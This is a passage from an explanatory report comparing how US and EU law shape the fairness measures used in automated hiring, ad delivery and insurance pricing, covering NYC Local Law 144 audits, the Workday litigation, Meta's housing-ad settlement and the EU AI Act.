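The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

The median gives the auditor a single cutoff when employers use different ones, but an employer may interview far fewer than half of its applicants. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, if the employer interviewed only those who scored 90 or more, its actual ratio would be 0.33, but the city's formula would still give 1.0.

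Combining sex and race also produces some very small groups. In a worked example from the City of New York with about 2,600 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selects seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. An auditor could leave these women out, because the rules allow auditors to exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

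Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a disparate impact lawsuit. The audit also includes no evidence that the tool is related to the job. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that this relationship to the job matters most in any screening device. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it settled a case in 2021 against a trucking company that had rejected women using a test, but could not show that the test was related to driving. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. An audit like New York's would have revealed the gap between men and women, but not the company's lack of evidence for its test.

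### Few employers published audits

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The same software can therefore require an audit at one employer but not at another, depending on how each uses it. Each employer decides whether its tool is covered.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not call the other employers non-compliant, because an employer without a published audit might have no automated tool, consider its tool outside the law, or be keeping a bad result private. Keeping it private can make financial sense, because a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more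 than the maximum penalty, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year.

A longer search found more audits, but still not many. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% used applicant tracking software. The gap between these two figures overstates how many companies broke the law, since not all such software scores or ranks people.

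The published results look good or bad depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can hold because each audit includes many ratios. If an audit had 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, it would have a 56% chance of containing at least one such ratio. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing all men with all women.

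Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the tool had evaluated some people whose race or sex the auditor did not know. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change a group's selection rate. If a group has $n$ known applicants, $k$ of them selected, and $x$ people in the audit have no recorded group, then the group's true rate lies between

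$$\frac{k}{n+x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k+x}{n+x}.$$

Suppose the tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, the most successful group's selection rate is 50%, and another 50 people have no recorded group. The published ratio is 0.90, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. Using such bounds, the researchers found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The calculation is deliberately extreme because it assigns everyone with missing data to a single group. When the researchers instead distributed these people in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

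Some audits contained little or no information about the employer that published them. The city lets auditors pool data from several employers, and JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's video-interview software that appeared to include results from the same analyses. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. At least one auditor generated the scores with a random number generator, which would produce similar selection rates for every group no matter how biased the tool was.

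The audits cannot show whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, because employers with good results had more reason to publish and nobody has comparable figures from before the law. The audits do show that when a law requires a ratio to be published but does not require it to reach any particular value, vendors can present the resulting documents as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

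### Enforcement since the state audit

The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement system "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, the latest official review. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached DCWP, so a low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

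DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partially. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency would not create a process for finding violations before receiving complaints. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts Local Law 144 audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

The agency has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner from the FTC, a larger budget and staff, and a research division for investigations that involve data. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But much of the agency's recent work concerns prices and subscriptions, and more staff alone will not settle which tools the law covers.

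### What hiring vendors claimed and tested

Vendors had adopted the adverse impact ratio before New York required it. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy, 2020) examined the public claims of 18 vendors of hiring assessments and found that those that explained how they tested for bias usually referred to the four-fifths rule. The study relied on what vendors chose to disclose, and it predates both Local Law 144 and the spread of large language models in hiring. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) summarizes the 2020 study's main finding as "limited, non-comparable evidence" of fairness.

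An employer cannot tell from group ratios which decisions to reconsider. Barach's software addresses this problem by replacing each candidate's protected traits and their close proxies with the values of the more successful group, scoring the candidate again, and flagging the decision if the result changes. This applies counterfactual invariance to individual decisions. On the Adult income data, a reviewer who looked at the 5% of decisions the software ranked highest would find 55% of the candidates harmed by the protected inputs, compared with 6% if the reviewer chose decisions by group membership.

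The comparison favours the software, because Barach counts a candidate as harmed only if the decision about them changes in this same test. The experiment therefore does not measure harm from proxies the developer failed to list. The adverse impact ratio also stayed below parity after the flagged decisions were corrected, because inputs that counted as merit still correlated with the protected traits. An employer that used the software to satisfy counterfactual invariance could still publish a low ratio under Local Law 144.

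### *Mobley v. Workday* and the liability of vendors

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies, but most buy their software from vendors. A California lawsuit could make vendors directly liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its platform. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but let the case continue on the theory that it was an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it.

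In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed people aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that this stage has a low standard of proof. HR Dive reports that Workday later argued that federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the trial court in California had rejected it in an earlier case.

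In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' newer claims to proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin held that California's discrimination law could apply to people outside the state because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability. Workday responded that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits," which answers a claim of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact.

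On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three features at issue: one compares a résumé with a job posting, one measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two different companies built these features, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a hearing on the age claim is set for March 9, 2027.

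No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, but the dispute over grouping the claims still matters for measurement. If customers configure the software so differently that their applicants have no common complaint, a selection rate pooled across customers is weak evidence about any one of them. Yet New York allows employers to rely on such pooled figures. And because Local Law 144 covers only race, ethnicity and sex, a vendor could publish a complete audit without calculating a ratio for older applicants, who are now bringing the largest organized claim against a hiring vendor.

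### Illinois, California and Colorado

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI in hiring or other employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating on the basis of a protected trait. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait and requires them to notify people when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment applies a disparate impact standard but does not specify how large a gap must be to count as discrimination, and developers who remove zip codes must still decide which disparity to measure.

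In California, by contrast, Civil Rights Council regulations in force since October 1, 2025 apply existing employment discrimination law to automated decision tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, relevant to a claim or defence. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. Employers therefore have a reason to act on a bad result as well as to calculate it, although the regulations do not guarantee that a good ratio will win the case.

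Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

Colorado had planned the most demanding state law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it did not specify a fairness measure. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) criticizes this omission in AI bills generally, because a developer could pick a measure its model satisfies while an opponent picks one the model fails. *Algorithmic fairness* also objects that such bills lack the later steps of a disparate impact case, in which a company can justify a disparity.

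The act never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block it. A presidential order in December 2025 had criticized the act as excessive regulation, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that the suit relied on the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, and on May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

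The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including decisions on employment and education. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes duties of transparency and documentation, along with rights for the people affected. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers will therefore have to explain their tools to Colorado users, but the new law gives them much less reason to optimize any fairness measure. The state's older discrimination laws still apply. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law, though EPIC, a privacy organization, thinks the changes may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

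### Meta's target for housing advertisements

An advertising platform can discriminate even when the advertiser does not. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for jobs and housing with neutral targeting. Facebook's delivery system still showed some of them to audiences that differed sharply by race or sex, because it predicted who would respond to each advertisement.

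In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case on the same day. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System, which works in five steps:

1. Meta estimates the makeup of the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices.
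2. Once enough people have seen the advertisement, the system counts its impressions by sex and estimated race. An impression is one showing of the advertisement to one person. Meta estimates race from surnames and addresses and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.
3. The system compares the two distributions.
4. If they differ, a controller trained by reinforcement learning raises or lowers the advertisement's value in later auctions for users' attention. The advertisement then wins more often with some users and less often with others.
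5. The system measures the audience again and repeats the process until the campaign ends.

According to Meta, the controller does not receive an individual's sex or estimated race when it adjusts the auction. In this way it is like the training methods that use a trait to guide a model but keep it out of the final decision. The controller must therefore rely on other information that correlates with sex or race.

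The settlement's measure of variance is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two distributions to match. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the eligible audience and receives a share $q_g$ of the impressions, then

$$V=\tfrac12\sum_g|p_g-q_g|.$$

If women are half of the eligible audience and receive 65% of the impressions, the variance is 15%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of covered advertisements when measured by sex and 81.0% when measured by estimated race. The consulting firm Guidehouse was the independent reviewer.

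Zero variance means that each group receives the same number of impressions per eligible person, which is demographic parity for advertising. But with a tolerance of 10%, the measure protects large groups better than small ones. If a platform shows no ads to a group that makes up 8% of the eligible audience, and the other groups keep their relative shares, the variance is 8%. That is within the limit, even though the adverse impact ratio is zero.

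Meta's engineers reported a significant improvement in their measure after applying the system to all American housing advertisements (Timmaraju and colleagues, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Meta also agreed to extend the system to employment and credit advertisements.

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system with real advertisements in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They confirmed that it reduces variance but questioned how much this helps users. In their tests, the system raised the cost of reaching each person, so advertisers with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also identified three weaknesses in the settlement's terms.

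The settlement counts impressions rather than people. If 100 men see an apartment listing once and 50 women see it twice, men and women receive equal numbers of impressions, but half as many women learn about the apartment. Meta can reduce variance by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to anyone new. It could also meet the targets while applying the system only to small advertisers. The researchers built a simpler alternative that reduced disparities at a lower cost to advertisers and reached more people in every group, so the higher cost came from Meta's design and not from the goal of reducing disparities.

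The measure also uses the advertiser's chosen audience as its baseline. If a landlord's targeting makes mostly white users eligible to see an ad, a delivery system that matches that audience's racial makeup exactly has zero variance. Meta limits targeting options for housing ads, but the settlement's measure does not assess whether those limits are sufficient.

The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended it, the targets no longer bind Meta, although the Fair Housing Act still applies to its advertisements. HUD proposed in January to delete its disparate impact regulations, but private plaintiffs can still rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. Neither the decision nor the regulations contain Meta's 10% limit, so a platform without a settlement would have to justify its own measure to show compliance.

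### Actuarial fairness

Insurers have their own idea of fairness, which is older than the computer science literature. A price is actuarially fair if it matches the expected cost of the policyholder's claims. If $L$ is the cost of claims and $x$ is what the insurer knows about a person, the fair price before expenses and profit is

$$\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}[L\mid X=x].$$

State insurance laws commonly prohibit rates that are "unfairly discriminatory." Insurers have traditionally understood this to mean that people with the same expected losses should pay the same price, and that prices should differ only when risk differs. Under this reading, a large gap between the average prices of two groups is not unfair in itself.

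Actuarial fairness resembles calibration. A calibrated insurer's prices satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[L\mid \pi(X)=c,\,G=g]=c\quad\text{for every price } c \text{ and group } g,$$

so that people who pay $1,000 cost the insurer $1,000 on average, whichever group they belong to. But an insurer can set actuarially fair prices for the information it has without achieving this. The blind insurer in the red-car example charged every driver the average cost of $1,300, although Asian drivers cost it only $500 each and the others $1,500.

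If the insurer knew drivers' race, it could detect the error by comparing loss ratios, the usual industry statistic. The loss ratio is the cost of claims divided by premiums. It would be 38% for Asian drivers and 115% for the others. Like a comparison of a lender's returns from different groups, this comparison excludes the people the company refused.

### Colorado's test for life insurers

A 2021 Colorado law, SB 21-169, limits the use of actuarial fairness as a defence when insurers use newer kinds of data. It forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or algorithms and models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. External data include credit history, purchasing habits and other information that life insurers did not traditionally use. The law is separate from Colorado's general AI act and was not repealed with it.

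The state's insurance division began with life insurers. Since November 2023 its regulations have required them to document their external data and models, assign responsibility for them to senior staff, and have a process for testing them. In September 2023 the division published a draft regulation that would specify the tests:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race from their first name, surname and address.
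2. It compares approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants.
3. It makes the same comparison for the premium per $1,000 of coverage.
4. If a gap is statistically significant and reaches five percentage points for approvals, or 5% for premiums, the insurer must examine whether its external data contribute to it.

The comparisons use regression, which separates the gap associated with race from the gap associated with other factors. For premiums, the model has roughly the form

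$$P=\alpha+\sum_g\beta_gG_g+\gamma^\top Z+\varepsilon,$$

where $P$ is the premium per $1,000, each $G_g$ indicates whether the person belongs to group $g$, and $Z$ contains conventional factors such as age, sex, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy. The insurer tests the coefficients $\beta_g$, which measure the difference from white policyholders with the same values of $Z$.

Suppose an insurer charges $3 per $1,000 to people who do not use tobacco and $9 to those who do. If 10% of group A and 20% of group B use tobacco, the average prices are $3.60 and $4.20. Group B pays about 17% more, but the gap disappears once the insurer controls for tobacco. If the insurer then adds a score based on purchasing habits that raises group B's prices by an average of $0.30, the gap after controlling for tobacco is $0.30, or about 8% of group A's average price, and the insurer must investigate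 the score.

The result depends on which factors count as controls. If the insurer could include the purchasing score in $Z$, the additional $0.30 would be attributed to the score and the regression would show no racial gap. Colorado prevents this by allowing only a short list of conventional factors as controls. But the purchasing score might predict deaths accurately, in which case an insurer that removed it would charge some people less than their expected claims and others more. Under the draft, a gap in the first test is a reason for a closer look and does not by itself require the insurer to abandon the score.

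Estimating race adds uncertainty, as it does in lending. An insurer could find a gap of 4% when the true gap is 6%, and so never reach the next stage. The thresholds also remain a proposal until the division adopts them in a final regulation. Insurers report on compliance to the division, not the public, so there is no collection of insurance audits like the one researchers assembled in New York, and there is little public evidence on whether the rules have changed prices.

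### One model under the three measures

Suppose a model scores 1,000 people, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and a company selects the 500 with the highest scores. An employer would interview them, a platform would show each of them an advertisement once, and an insurer would approve them. Suppose also that one legitimate factor, such as a required skill for the employer or tobacco use for the insurer, separates stronger candidates from weaker ones.

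| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger candidates selected | 396 of 440 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Weaker candidates selected | 36 of 360 (10%) | 14 of 140 (10%) |
| All candidates selected | 432 of 800 (54%) | 68 of 200 (34%) |

The employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.34/0.54 = 0.63, well below the four-fifths threshold. The platform would be within its limit, with a variance of 6.4%, because group B makes up 20% of the eligible audience and receives 13.6% of the impressions. The insurer would find no gap after controlling for the legitimate factor.

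| Measure | Result | Benchmark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio (hiring) | 0.63 | 0.8, by convention only | Fails |
| Audience variance (advertising) | 6.4% | At most 10% | Passes |
| Approval gap after controls (insurance) | 0 points | Below 5 points | Passes |

The platform's result depends on the groups' relative sizes. If A and B were equally large and the selection rates stayed at 54% and 34%, group B would receive 39% of the impressions instead of half. The variance would be about 11%, which is above the limit, even though the model would treat members of each group as before.

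The hiring and insurance results can also be reversed. Suppose 140 of the 200 people in group B are stronger candidates, but the model selects only 98 of them, or 70%, along with 6 of the 60 weaker ones. Group B's overall selection rate is now 52%, and the impact ratio is 0.96. An employer could confidently publish that ratio, but strong candidates from group B would be 20 percentage points less likely to be selected than equally strong candidates from group A. A linear regression that controlled for candidates' strength would show an average gap of about 13 points, enough for Colorado's draft to require further testing.

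In the original example, the insurer passes only because the factor that divides the candidates is a permitted control. If the same factor came from purchased consumer data, the insurer could not control for it, and the test would show the full 20-point gap between the groups' approval rates.

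## European discrimination law and the measures it favours

If legal liability influences which fairness measure developers choose, developers working under different laws should choose different measures. The European Union is a useful comparison because its two doctrines resemble the American pair but leave companies with different defences. EU directives set minimum standards, which member states may exceed. The directives cover race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment, but only race and sex in access to goods and services.

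### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably "on grounds of" a protected trait than a real or hypothetical person in a comparable situation. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, point out that US disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent, while direct discrimination requires no moral wrongdoing.

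A company accused of direct discrimination also has few defences. The main one in employment is a genuine occupational requirement. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims. Colorado's draft test for life insurers, by contrast, lists sex among the factors an insurer may control for.

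Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage" without an objective justification. The CJEU introduced the idea in *Bilka* (1986), a case about a company pension that excluded part-time workers. If far more women than men worked part-time, the exclusion could discriminate against women without mentioning sex.

Once a worker shows such a disadvantage, the employer has to prove that its rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. According to Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, a rule is necessary only if it is the least discriminatory option available and strikes an acceptable balance between the employer's interests and the worker's. This standard is closer to the duty to search that Black and colleagues proposed than to Title VII, under which the complainant must produce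 a less discriminatory alternative. Kelly-Lyth concludes that an employer should adopt a less biased model if it is equally accurate and reasonably obtainable.

An alternative can come from changing a model's input, as a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits shows. The tax administration used Dutch citizenship as a factor in a model that selected applications for closer scrutiny, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues explain that, according to the authority, the administration could instead have checked whether applicants were Dutch, were EU nationals registered in a Dutch municipality, or had a valid residence permit. That input would have reflected the rules on who could claim the benefit.

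Scholars disagree about how demanding the justification stage is. Kelly-Lyth quotes one scholar who expects most machine learning systems to pass it and another who argues that an accurate model will usually outperform any human alternative. Kelly-Lyth replies that courts could refuse to accept accuracy alone as a justification and require employers to explain why each input is relevant.

### When a proxy is direct discrimination

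American developers usually treat a proxy as a disparate impact problem unless someone chose it to exclude a group. European scholars mostly made the equivalent assumption, treating such proxies as indirect discrimination, until Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that some biases in widely used algorithms might be direct discrimination.

This argument builds on cases in which a court found a criterion inseparable from a protected trait. In *Dekker* (1990), the CJEU held that a decision based on pregnancy was direct sex discrimination. In the British case *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The court found direct discrimination against men, because those aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not.

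Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, turned these cases into two tests for a model:

1. **Proxy capacity:** an input, or a combination of inputs, has an "inextricable link" to a protected trait.
2. **Proxy use:** the model relies on that input, and this significantly contributes to a worse result for the person.

Courts have not settled how closely a criterion must be linked to a protected trait for its use to be direct discrimination. British judges require that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the trait. The CJEU has been more flexible, holding that an employer's ban on large religious, political or philosophical symbols could be direct discrimination, although the ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), it refused to treat country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth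 and colleagues infer that a statistical correlation is not enough and that the criterion must apply to the person *because of* the trait. Using a postcode that merely correlates with ethnicity would then be assessed as indirect discrimination.

They illustrated the first test on the Adult income data, in which one field records each person's relationship to the head of the household. This field's mutual information with sex, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the "husband" category contains 19,715 men and one woman, and the "wife" category contains 2,328 women and three men. A developer who screened inputs only for a high overall association could miss this. Combinations of inputs that reveal sex are harder to find. If a school once admitted only boys, attendance alone may reveal little about a person's sex, but attendees above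 a certain age are all men.

For a developer, this mainly means that neither accuracy nor equal selection rates would excuse such a proxy. Suppose a hiring model deducts points for attending a women's college and adds points for a hobby more common among women. The model might select men and women at equal rates, but a graduate of the women's college could still claim that she lost the job because of her sex. The relevant test is whether changing the proxy in her application improves the result. The law on direct discrimination therefore favours a form of counterfactual invariance over the adverse impact ratio.

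Blindness, or leaving a protected trait out of a model's inputs, is less useful as a defence under European discrimination law. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) makes this point about British law, which has no general ban on considering a protected trait. A British court looks for the reason behind the less favourable treatment, so leaving out the trait does not settle whether the treatment was discriminatory.

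The theory remains largely untested on machine learning. Nobody knows how complicated a combination of inputs a court would accept as a single proxy. A developer who checks thousands of combinations will also find some that match a trait by chance. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues present their tests as a way to find warning signs and caution against using them to certify a model. Other researchers, including Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, still expect most cases to fall under indirect discrimination.

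### Contextual judgement and conditional demographic disparity

Indirect discrimination requires a comparison between groups, but the CJEU has set no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. In *Kalliri*, it found that a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits disadvantaged "far more women than men." In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for unfair dismissal. The Court held that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men qualified. The ratio of the two rates is 0.89, so the four-fifths rule would have given the same answer.

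A claimant may not need statistics from the company. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that her university's exam software often failed to recognize her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that her experience and published research on facial recognition were enough to shift the burden of proof to the university, which later proved that it had not discriminated.

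Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell concluded from the case law that nobody can fully automate a test for discrimination in Europe, because judges decide case by case whom to compare and how large a gap matters. They proposed that companies report a statistic to inform those decisions, without a threshold for passing. Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected, among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect.

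Divide $n$ applicants into sets by a factor that might justify different results, such as qualifications, and let set $i$ contain $n_i$ people. For group $B$, the disparity in each set and its weighted average are

$$D_i=\Pr(G=B\mid \hat Y=0,\,i)-\Pr(G=B\mid \hat Y=1,\,i),\qquad \text{CDD}=\frac1n\sum_i n_iD_i.$$

A positive value means that group B makes up more of the rejections than of the selections.

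The two hiring examples from the comparison of American measures show the difference this makes. In the first, the model selects strong candidates at the same rate in both groups, but a smaller share of group B's candidates are strong. In the second, it selects strong candidates from group B less often than equally strong candidates from group A.

| | B's share of rejections | B's share of selections | Disparity |
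|---|---|---|---|
| First example, everyone | 26.4% | 13.6% | 12.8 points |
| Stronger candidates | 12.0% | 12.0% | 0 |
| Weaker candidates | 28.0% | 28.0% | 0 |
| Second example, everyone | 20.7% | 19.4% | 1.3 points |
| Stronger candidates | 48.8% | 19.8% | 29.0 points |
| Weaker candidates | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0 |

The conditional disparity is zero in the first example. In the second, 580 of the 1,000 applicants are stronger candidates, so the disparity is 0.58 × 29.0, or 16.8 points. The adverse impact ratio leads to the opposite conclusions, at 0.63 in the first example and 0.96 in the second.

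The result depends heavily on how the company divides the applicants. If managers' biased reviews determine who counts as a stronger candidate, the measure can hide the bias. Grazioso and colleagues compare choosing a conditioning factor to the objective justification in a legal case. A developer who makes that choice alone has partly decided whether the disparity is justified before anyone challenges it.

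Amazon has included conditional demographic disparity in SageMaker Clarify, its software for checking models for bias. This makes the measure available to many commercial developers, but it does not show how many use it or whether they do so because of European law.

### The argument about preserving bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also criticized measures that compare error rates. According to Kelly-Lyth's summary of their argument, a measure is "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor satisfies it, because the measure treats the world recorded in the data as neutral. Equalized odds meets this definition but demographic parity does not, as in the example of the lender with a perfect predictor.

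They assume that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing existing inequalities as well as preventing new discrimination. If so, a company that relies on a bias-preserving measure should have to explain why the existing inequality is an acceptable starting point. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of a hiring model that accurately predicts who will be promoted quickly at a company whose managers unconsciously prefer men.

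The premise can be challenged because Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues found that the CJEU does not apply this aim consistently. They discuss *YS v NK*, in which a cut to large pensions affected more men than women. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, reasoned that the effect reflected men's higher pay and that the cut needed less justification because it did not worsen inequality between the sexes. A company might similarly argue that a model that only reproduces a gap does not worsen it. The comparison is weak if the model disadvantages women, because the pension cut mainly affected the better-paid group.

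Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues also distinguish between records that misrepresent people and records that accurately describe an unequal society. For example, past hiring decisions may understate women's ability, whereas records may be accurate in showing that fewer women trained for technical jobs, even if this is because others discouraged them. Comparing error rates is still useful when the records are accurate, but misleading when they are wrong.

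In medicine, equal selection rates can be the wrong goal. Grazioso and colleagues point out that when a disease is more common in one sex, doctors do not want a model to diagnose it equally often in men and women. Equal error rates are more useful to them. The argument about preserving bias is therefore stronger when the recorded outcome reflects someone's opinion, as a promotion does, than when it is a physical fact such as an illness.

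### The AI Act's rules on bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies certain uses, including hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. Providers of these systems, meaning the companies that develop them or have them developed, must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, health or safety. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. But as Grazioso and colleagues note, the Act does not specify how to measure bias. It leaves the choice to providers, technical standards bodies and, ultimately, the interpretation of discrimination law.

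These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the change. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A vendor with an older hiring model therefore has a reason to avoid redesigning it.

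The amendment also let more companies use sensitive data to look for bias. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a replaces that provision and extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. It does not require those additional companies to look for bias. The permission has been in force since July 27, 2026, more than a year before the first duties begin.

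The processing must be "strictly necessary," a standard that Europe's data protection bodies had recommended in January, according to the National Law Review. A company must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must then control and document access to the data it processes, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

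American lenders mostly have to estimate race. A European lender may now have a legal basis for using actual records of ethnic origin, but it still has to obtain them. The ban on sharing those records would also make it hard to give them to an independent auditor of the kind New York requires. European companies need no special permission to use data on sex or age, so they may find it easier to test for disparities in those categories than by ethnicity.

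### Evidence that European developers choose differently

There are good legal arguments that European developers should choose different measures, but very little evidence that they do. No published research on European developers appears comparable to the interviews with American lenders or the collection of New York hiring audits. The AI Act's duties on bias cannot yet explain much about developers' choices, because companies do not have to meet them until late 2027.

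The case study *Counterfactual fairness* describes an Italian lawsuit over a food delivery platform's ranking of its riders, which was based partly on whether they had been absent. The company used a simulation to avoid deducting points when a rider had an accident at work or the platform malfunctioned. The court concluded that the company had ignored other reasons for absence by choice, not because of a technical limitation. The case study also finds that the court's definition of direct discrimination closely resembles counterfactual fairness, but does not suggest that the company used that measure to design its ranking.

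Existing research may lead European developers to use American fairness measures. Weerts and colleagues observed in 2024 that most work on algorithmic discrimination had focused on disparate impact, a US doctrine, and had produced measures suited to it. A developer in Paris who downloads a standard fairness toolkit may therefore start by comparing selection rates, as a developer in New York would.

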